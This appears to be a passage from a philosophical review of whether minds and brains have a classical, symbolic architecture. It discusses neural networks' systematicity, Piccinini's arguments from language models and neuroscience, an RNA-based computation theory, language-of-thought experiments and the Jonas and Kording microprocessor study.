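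The network also depended heavily on its training. All its training rules produced between two and eight discs, and it could not learn a rule that repeated something nine times or only once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably handle that length, even though it had been trained on shorter and longer ones.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) had already tested a related version of the network in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. They found that 179 of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni had set aside for testing used combinations of operations that, apart from the particular words and colours, had also occurred in training. High scores could therefore reflect memory for familiar patterns. On the three languages where it did worst, the network got only 41%, 52% and 54% of the answers right, and in one of them it treated the word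 for "twice" as if it meant "three times".

*Whither symbols*, by Lake, McCoy and three colleagues, draws the opposite conclusion about networks in general. It points out that about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training text. It accepts that small changes in wording can still disrupt large models, but argues that people are not perfectly systematic either. For example, knowledge about the world affects how both people and models judge whether an argument is valid.

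The failures of Lake and Baroni's network do not refute this, because that network was small and its training narrow. Goodale and Mascarenhas also mention that GPT-4 scored only 58% on the same kind of task, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its score is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. If the dispute were only about behaviour, better models might well settle it in the networks' favour.

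Goodale and Mascarenhas think a network can behave systematically without explaining why minds are systematic. They imagine minds that have exactly four thoughts: that a loves a, a loves b, b loves a and b loves b. A network could store these as a list and behave systematically, but the list would not explain why every such mind has all four thoughts and never just three. A grammar with two names and a verb does explain this, unless someone complicates the grammar to exclude one of the thoughts.

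One could reply that training provides the missing explanation. A network with limited space and very varied data does better if it reuses the same vector for a word in many positions, and McCoy and colleagues found that models do this. But they also note that networks often fail on new combinations. In one earlier study, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may give a network well-structured vectors only for the combinations in its data. Its systematicity would then be limited by the variety of that data.

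The training data also make it harder to use language models to explain human thought, because the people who wrote the text were already systematic. *Whither symbols* answers that human beings, too, grow up surrounded by language and other symbolic systems. That may be part of the explanation, but by the paper's own estimate a person learns language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, whereas large models learn from trillions, and models trained on a human-sized amount are much less impressive. Language models therefore show that a network can produce a great deal of systematic behaviour, but they don't yet explain why people always seem to be systematic.

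### Why Piccinini calls language models nonclassical

Piccinini counts language models as evidence against classicism. He calls them nonclassical because they represent information as continuous values, process it with nondigital operations, capture many kinds of statistical patterns instead of encoding syntax explicitly, and learn by association instead of by testing hypotheses.

The point about continuous values holds for the network but not for the computer, which stores each value as a string of binary digits. These digits don't help the classicist, because they belong to the virtual machine's host and do not stand for words or thoughts. The model's input and output are a more serious complication. They consist of tokens, which come from a finite vocabulary in a definite order and so are digits by Piccinini's definition. He places networks with digital inputs and outputs but nondigital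 operations in a "grey area" between classical and nonclassical systems, and language models seem to belong there.

To decide whether a network treats its vectors as digits, we need to know whether later layers remove small deviations, as logic gates do, or respond to them. We can't tell from the type of operation either, since recovering John from the grid takes only multiplication and addition of numbers that could vary continuously, yet it returns exactly John.

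McCoy and colleagues' edits count against a strong reading of Piccinini's claim about syntax, because a model that follows grammatical structure must encode that structure somehow. Piccinini could reply that the model encodes it only implicitly, alongside much else. The full-stop vectors give this reply some support, since for complex sentences they fitted a formula based on word order much better than one based on grammar.

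Whether a system learns by association seems irrelevant to Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions, which concern representations and the processes that work on them. A system could meet both conditions whether it learned by association, by testing hypotheses, or not at all.

Classicists have argued that only a classical architecture could acquire and process language. Piccinini's strongest use of language models is to point out that the best artificial systems for doing so are networks that nobody built as classical machines. This point does not depend on how we classify the models. To defend their claim, classicists have to maintain that training produced a classical architecture inside the networks. McCoy and colleagues have found something like the data structures of such an architecture, but not yet the processors that would operate on them.

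## Evidence about whether brains have a classical architecture

Piccinini thinks neuroscientists know enough about how neurons signal, hold information and change to rule out classicism, but some of his evidence counts against only the more demanding versions of the theory.

### What each version needs

The weak version of the Classical language of thought needs components whose states digitally encode mental words and how they combine, and digital operations on those states. Piccinini traces the idea partly to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 modelled neurons as devices that carry out logical inferences. The moderate version adds a separate digital memory with its controllers, and the strong version adds stored programs. The strong version therefore needs parts that fetch and decode instructions, but it needs less fixed wiring for control because the instructions provide much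 of the control.

If brains have no digits at any level, all three versions are false. If they have digits but no separate memory, only the weak version can be true. If they have both but no stored programs, only the weak and moderate versions can be true.

### Six kinds of evidence from neurons

| What Piccinini cites | Versions it threatens | Sense of "implementation" it bears on |
|---|---|---|
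| The rate and timing of neural signals vary by degrees | All three | Second: neurons would not realise a digital architecture. The third fails too, because a stored machine needs a digital host |
| Codes that depend on place have graded activity and blurred boundaries | All three | Second, and the third for the same reason |
| Neurons add up their inputs over continuous time | All three | Second, and the third for the same reason |
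| Brain regions share functions and change what they do with the task | Moderate and strong | Second: no separate processors and memory |
| No known neural memory works like a bank of addressed cells | Moderate and strong | Second, and directly the third, which needs stored items that a processor can find |
| The same circuits process, remember and learn | Moderate and strong | Second, and the third in so far as it needs a memory separate from the processor |

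Most neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses. A spike either happens or doesn't, which is why McCulloch and Pitts treated it as a digit. But in an ordinary computer a clock divides time into slots, so a slot without a pulse can count as 0. Nothing divides a neuron's activity in this way, so a silence does not stand for a definite number of 0s. The neurons that receive spikes respond to their rate and exact timing, both of which vary continuously. In the 1990s some researchers looked for repeating groups of three or four precisely timed spikes, which could have served as a code, but the groups they found turned out to be statistical artefacts.

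This is strong evidence that single spikes are not digits, but weaker evidence about large groups of neurons. Piccinini accepts that groups often represent categories, such as walking as opposed to running. But he says that their activity remains graded, and that the neurons that respond to them use many features of that activity besides the category. This last claim matters most for the weak version, because a group can hold a digit only if the rest of the system ignores everything about the group's activity except which digit it holds. Piccinini gives the least detailed evidence for this claim.

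His point about place concerns areas such as the primary visual cortex, where neighbouring columns of cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. The location of activity therefore carries information, somewhat as the position of a digit shows whether it counts tens or units. Piccinini replies that activity within a column is graded and that columns blend into one another. The overlap between columns is a smaller problem for classicists than the graded activity, because two symbols can occupy overlapping tissue as long as other neurons can respond to each separately.

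A typical neuron adds up signals from thousands of others over continuous time and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Piccinini also counts inhibition between neurons as a difference from digital components, but a NOT gate does much the same when a high input turns its output off. His point that brains are "small-world" networks, with many local clusters and short paths between any two cells, also does little to distinguish brains from digital circuits, because a precisely wired circuit could have both properties.

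On modularity, Piccinini cites evidence that one region can take part in many functions and that several regions can perform the same function. Classicists can accept this, since a computer uses the same adder for its games and its spreadsheets. They have a harder time explaining why a region's operations change by degrees with the animal's task, because a digital processor has to do the same thing whenever it gets the same inputs and instruction. Piccinini says scientists still disagree about how far brains depart from strict modularity.

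His evidence about memory is more damaging. Brains can hold information by keeping neurons active, by sending waves of activity through a region, by strengthening or weakening connections, by switching connections on or off, and by growing new connections or new neurons. In all these cases, a group of neurons usually stores only the kind of information suited to its connections with the senses, the muscles or other regions. By contrast, a cell in a computer's memory can hold any digits, and the processor can find the cell whenever a program needs it.

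Piccinini traces his last point, about learning, to John von Neumann's 1958 comparison of brains and computers. A group of neurons changes its connections while it processes information, and it stores what it has learned in those same connections. A classical system can also learn during processing, because a program can update a table in memory after every step. The difficulty for the moderate and strong versions is that neurons use the same connections for processing, storage and learning.

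### Separate places for remembered items

Some recent recordings from monkeys look more like addressed storage. The monkeys saw three targets in succession, chosen from six that formed a hexagon, and had to reproduce the sequence after a delay. *Flexible control of sequence working memory in the macaque frontal cortex* (Chen et al., 2024) describes earlier recordings by the same team from neurons in the prefrontal cortex. Late in the delay, the team could separate the neurons' activity into "subspaces", one for each position in the sequence.

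Two neurons can illustrate what a subspace is. Suppose the sum of their firing rates encodes the first item and the difference encodes the second. Rates of 3 and 2 then encode 5 as the first item and 1 as the second. To change the second item to 3 without changing the first, the rates must become 4 and 1. Neither neuron encodes an item by itself, but a third neuron that adds the two rates will respond only to the first item. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (2026), which simulates the task, reports that the three subspaces in the monkeys were nearly at right angles, so a change in one item would hardly disturb the others.

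In *Mental programming of spatial sequences in working memory*, Tian, Chen and colleagues had monkeys put remembered locations in forward or backward order, depending on a visual cue. When the order had to change, the items moved from one position's neural subspace to another's in two steps. Two extra subspaces appeared temporarily during this process, much as a serial computer uses spare memory cells to swap two numbers.

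The relevant sense of "implementation" here is the second, realising an architecture. These neurons seem to form a memory that keeps an item's position separate from the item itself, so that any of the six locations can go in any of the three positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn's toy network, with one node for each whole thought, had no such structure.

The recordings don't show that the memory is digital, because the experimenters used only six locations and the activity would probably have formed six clusters even if the memory were analog. A better test would use targets at many points around a circle. If the remembered location drifted to one of a few fixed points and stayed there, that would suggest a digital memory. If it could settle anywhere, the memory would be analog.

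The subspaces also differ from a computer's memory cells, where the number in one cell does not limit the number in the next. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (2026) notes that the subspaces for different steps of a sequence are not independent. The correlations between neurons reflect the structure of the task, even when the animal is resting. This suggests a memory shaped by training for one kind of sequence, as Piccinini would expect.

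*Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (2025) describes what may be a more general mechanism, a subspace of neural activity that animals seem to reuse to hold different memories while they compare two tones. In one of the two regions studied, animals performed better when the activity patterns overlapped more. They did not use this subspace when they heard the tones passively, so something seems to engage it when a task requires it. This is a little like control, though a wired circuit could provide it without stored instructions.

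Nobody yet knows how each item gets to the right subspace. *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible clue in theta waves, a slow rhythm in the brain's electrical activity. The timing of spikes relative to this rhythm was linked to the subspace for a particular position, and the link broke down on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. The rhythm may help to direct items to their places, or it may be a by-product of whatever does. To show implementation in the third sense, executing a virtual machine, researchers would also need evidence that neurons store instructions and that these instructions select what happens to the items.

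### Could the memory be inside the cell?

In a 2009 book, the psychologist Randy Gallistel and the computer scientist Adam King argued that animals must have a memory they can write to and read from, separate from the processes that compute with it. For example, an ant that wanders in search of food can walk straight back to its nest. It could do this by keeping a running total of its movements, which means storing the total, reading it, adding the latest movement and storing the result. Gallistel and King argued that changes in the strength of connections between neurons could not provide such a memory.

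Piccinini objects to this argument, as he does to the one from systematicity, that a different nonclassical system might provide the memory. The ant illustrates his objection well, because a ball-and-disc integrator also keeps a running total and has no digits. The integrator's errors accumulate, but an ant may not need much accuracy. So an animal may need a memory that it can read and write, but not the digital read-write memory that the moderate version requires.

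Gallistel suggested that the memory might consist of molecules inside neurons, such as RNA. An RNA molecule is a sequence of units of four types, and Piccinini agrees that it has a digital structure. Akhlaghpour (2020), in *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation*, worked out how RNA could also do the computing.

In this model, short sequences in the RNA act as instructions, and enzymes carry them out by cutting the chain and joining the pieces. One instruction deletes an item, another swaps two items, and a third groups two items together, as brackets do. These three instructions, plus a way for strands to refer to themselves and one another, are enough to compute anything a Turing machine can. The enzymes must find where each group ends, and Akhlaghpour could not think of a plausible molecule that does this by counting brackets, so the two brackets of a pair are sequences that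 stick to each other. The chain between them folds into a loop, which an enzyme can treat as one item.

The model also has addresses. A strand begins with a sequence that serves as its address, and any strand carrying the matching sequence will stick to it, so that enzymes can splice in the contents. This finds a stored item without numbered locations, which would satisfy the broad reading of "address" that a universal Turing machine requires.

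Akhlaghpour simulated a program that adds two numbers of any size. To work out 6 + 2, a cell would need at least four copies of an RNA strand 2,518 units long and five copies of a shorter one. An addition takes roughly 10,000 cuts and joins. The cell's own machinery for splicing RNA needs about 30 seconds for two cuts and one join, so the sum would take about 28 hours if the steps happened one at a time. Many could happen at once, but Akhlaghpour accepts that an RNA computer could support thought only with more efficient programs or much faster enzymes. RNA also breaks down, with an average half-life of around 7 hours, so cells would have to copy lasting memories into DNA.

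If neurons did contain such a system, even the strong version of classicism could be true. The molecules would realise a digital architecture, and that architecture would execute stored programs. The evidence about spikes would not count against strong classicism, because spikes might only carry messages between the computers inside cells.

Piccinini has three replies, and the first two seem right. The first is that a material's ability to compute in some way does not show that brains use it that way. McCulloch and Pitts showed that simplified neurons could form logic circuits, and von Neumann used their scheme to describe digital computers, but real neurons turned out to work differently. The second is that a digital code needs careful control as well as digits, and nobody has found this control in cells.

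The third reply is that an RNA computer would have to convert its results into spikes, which are not digital, so even its discovery would not support classicism. This goes too far, because a digital computer can produce continuous output, as a laptop does when it sends music to its loudspeakers. The reply works only if thinking consists of the spikes themselves, which a defender of the RNA theory would deny.

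Some evidence links RNA to memory. Piccinini mentions that researchers have passed simple forms of learning between animals by transferring RNA. He thinks the molecules may record which genes a neuron should switch on or which cells it should connect to, and this would fit a nonclassical brain equally well. The theory can be tested because it predicts that cells edit RNA until it no longer matches the genes it came from, and that these edits affect behaviour. Scientists have found little such editing so far, but Akhlaghpour points out that the usual software discards RNA sequences that don't match the genome, so the search has hardly begun.

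Akhlaghpour also raises a problem for the neural alternative. The assembly calculus, an idealised model in which groups of neurons act as symbols, reproduced a Turing machine's tape, but something outside the network had to carry out the logic of the machine's moving head. If this is right, Piccinini concedes too much when he says the model shows how spiking neurons could manipulate assemblies to perform Turing-complete computation.

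### Evidence from behaviour

The cognitive neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues believe that people have several internal languages, similar to programming languages, in which they compress patterns. A sequence of 16 sounds that alternates between high and low is easy to compress, because it can be described as "high, low, eight times." A sequence that alternates between pairs needs a slightly longer description, "two high, two low, four times." An irregular sequence may have no description shorter than a list of the sounds.

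In 2023 Fosca Al Roumi, Dehaene and two colleagues played people 16-sound sequences like these and sometimes changed one of the sounds. The longer a sequence's shortest description was, the harder it was for people to spot the change, and the more their brains responded to the sequence once they had learned it. The brain areas involved overlapped much more with those for arithmetic than with those for language.

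Piccinini reports that monkeys either don't compress regular sequences in this way or learn to do so more slowly, while preschool children and unschooled adults fall between monkeys and schooled adults. He guesses that repeated practice, especially at school, builds a compressed code for sensations and movements. He lists five possible explanations of the findings, ranging from a compressed code made of ordinary graded activity to digital programs, and only the last would entail the strong version.

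A short description need not be a program, and any system that makes use of repetition will find a repetitive sequence easier. Dehaene's results are more specific, because difficulty followed the length of descriptions in one particular formal language. Like the response times that Pylyshyn studied, this is evidence about the algorithm, but a network that processed nested repetitions without digits could produce much the same ranking of difficulty.

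Quilty-Dunn and colleagues base their case for a language of thought on a wider range of behaviour. They look for six properties: separate parts, roles that stay the same whatever fills them, predicates applied to subjects, logical operators such as "not" and "or", use in automatic inference, and abstract content. They claim that these properties tend to occur together, not that every language of thought must have all six.

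In *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum reply to critics who think the paper's six properties of a language of thought are too easy to find. One of their examples comes from visual memory. People remembering several objects sometimes recall one with another's colour. They also tend to forget an object's features one at a time rather than together. These results could have turned out otherwise, and they suggest that memory holds colour and shape as separate parts.

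Another example concerns young children's logic. An adult hides one sweet in a single cup and another in one of a pair of cups, without showing the child which of the pair has it. Only the single cup is certain to hold a sweet, but children up to about three years old choose it only about half the time. The psychologist Susan Carey takes this to mean that a child imagines the sweet in one of the pair and treats that as fact, without thinking "it is in this one or that one". When three-year-olds had to throw a cup away instead, they chose one of the pair 81% of the time. Carey's account can explain this, because a child who has settled on one cup will regard its partner as empty.

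Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think the children may understand "or" but that the task demands too much of their memory. They cite a 2023 study by Alderete and Xu with two transparent gumball machines, one of which was certain to produce the gumball the child wanted while the other only might. Three-year-olds chose the right machine about 90% of the time. This shows they can tell "must" from "might" when they can see the possibilities. It is less clear that they use a symbol for "or", since a child could choose the machine with the better odds.

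Piccinini replies to such cases that an animal can do what a logical rule prescribes without having symbols for the rule. An animal that sees that one of two cups is empty and goes to the other has done the equivalent of reasoning with "or" and "not", but fairly simple networks can do that too. A brain can also link a colour to an object without a sentence that says the object has that colour. The subspaces in monkeys support him on this point, because they separate positions from their contents without any sign of sentences.

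### Structured thoughts without symbolic computation

Chalmers gives a general reason why classicism is hard to establish from behavioural evidence in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*. The first hypothesis is that thoughts have sentence-like structure. For example, the thought that Biden is president combines a representation of Biden with one that also occurs in thoughts about other presidents. The second, which Chalmers attributes to Fodor, is that the brain computes with these representations directly, so that the smallest parts that mean something are also the smallest parts the computation works on.

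Chalmers accepts the first hypothesis and rejects the second. In most neural networks, many units together represent a word, while the basic operations apply to individual units. Such a network can have structured thoughts without symbolic computation, so Chalmers thinks it is misleading to say that structured networks merely implement a language of thought. In the usual sense he has in mind, implementing an algorithm means carrying out a more detailed version of it with the same inputs and outputs. The networks that interest him do a great deal of processing that no symbolic algorithm does, which probably accounts for much of their success.

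Piccinini agrees that some human thoughts are language-like, because people understand and produce speech, many think in inner speech, and some of their thoughts involve grammatical features, such as tense, that may not exist outside language. He rejects only the claim that the brain encodes and processes these thoughts digitally.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer Chalmers that combining representations is already a kind of computation. Much of their evidence also concerns how people use structured thoughts when they track objects or draw conclusions, not just how they store them. This shows that some processes respond to structure, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's second condition. But it doesn't show that the basic operations work on whole symbols, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow that they may not. They also allow that a network might have a language of thought without mechanisms that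 look especially symbolic. A classicist who claims that the brain has a digital architecture therefore needs other evidence.

Chalmers's distinction between symbolic and other computation is not the same as the distinction between digital and nondigital computation. One of his examples of structured thought without symbolic computation is a proposal that builds concepts from combinators, which are simple operations like the deleting and grouping in the RNA model. Combinators are discrete, but they mean nothing by themselves. So if scientists found Akhlaghpour's computer in neurons, it would be digital, but they would still have to find out whether its basic operations worked on whole thoughts and words or on meaningless pieces of them.

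### Could neuroscientists detect a classical layer?

Someone who suspects that the brain might have a hidden classical layer could cite *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017). The study simulated every transistor of the 6502 microprocessor while the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Method | What they found | How it compares with the chip's real organisation |
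|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several "types", one of which stores digital states | There is only one physical type; the groups reflect a mixture of local and wider circuitry |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two and 186 for only one | No transistor is specific to a game; they belong to circuits such as adders |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few tracked brightness closely | The examples they examined had no direct connection with brightness |
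| Average the activity in each area | Rhythms that resembled those in brains | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Use one area's past activity to predict another's | The registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic | Correct, but in one game the method missed the influence in the other direction, from the accumulator to the registers |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both are real features of the chip |

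These methods gave Jonas and Kording a lot of accurate information but very little understanding of the chip. If they had not already known how it worked, the results would have given them no reason to think that it fetches instructions from memory, decodes them and carries them out in turn. The 186 transistors show why it is risky to infer a brain region's function from what patients lose when it is damaged, and the by-product rhythms are a reason to be careful when interpreting theta waves.

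Greg James and two colleagues did the finer tracing that Piccinini cited in reply. They dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope as a mosaic of 72 images, and traced the wires between 3,510 transistors with software and by eye. This gave them a complete wiring diagram, but Jonas and Kording started from that diagram and their methods still failed. Tracing can therefore recover a machine's connections well enough to simulate it without revealing how they are organised.

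The study gives classicists some hope, since it shows that standard methods can miss a classical architecture. But the methods did detect some signs of it. The chip's transistors were plainly either on or off, a group of them stored digital states, and the overall activity followed a clock and a signal for reading and writing memory. Nobody has found comparable signs in brains. This could be partly because brain recordings are much poorer, though the most obvious variables in brains are graded. A classical layer made of patterns across thousands of neurons also might not show such signs in any single cell. A stored program would be even harder to see, because a program like Donkey Kong is in memory, and the chip contains only the machinery that reads it.

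Jonas and Kording suggest several things that would have helped them, such as experiments that isolate a single computation. The most obvious, they say, is a better theory, because if they had known that the chip contained adders, they could have looked for them. Classicists could provide such a theory by saying which patterns of activity they think are the symbols. Experimenters could then change a pattern slightly and see whether the neurons that read it respond to the change or, like a logic gate, do not.
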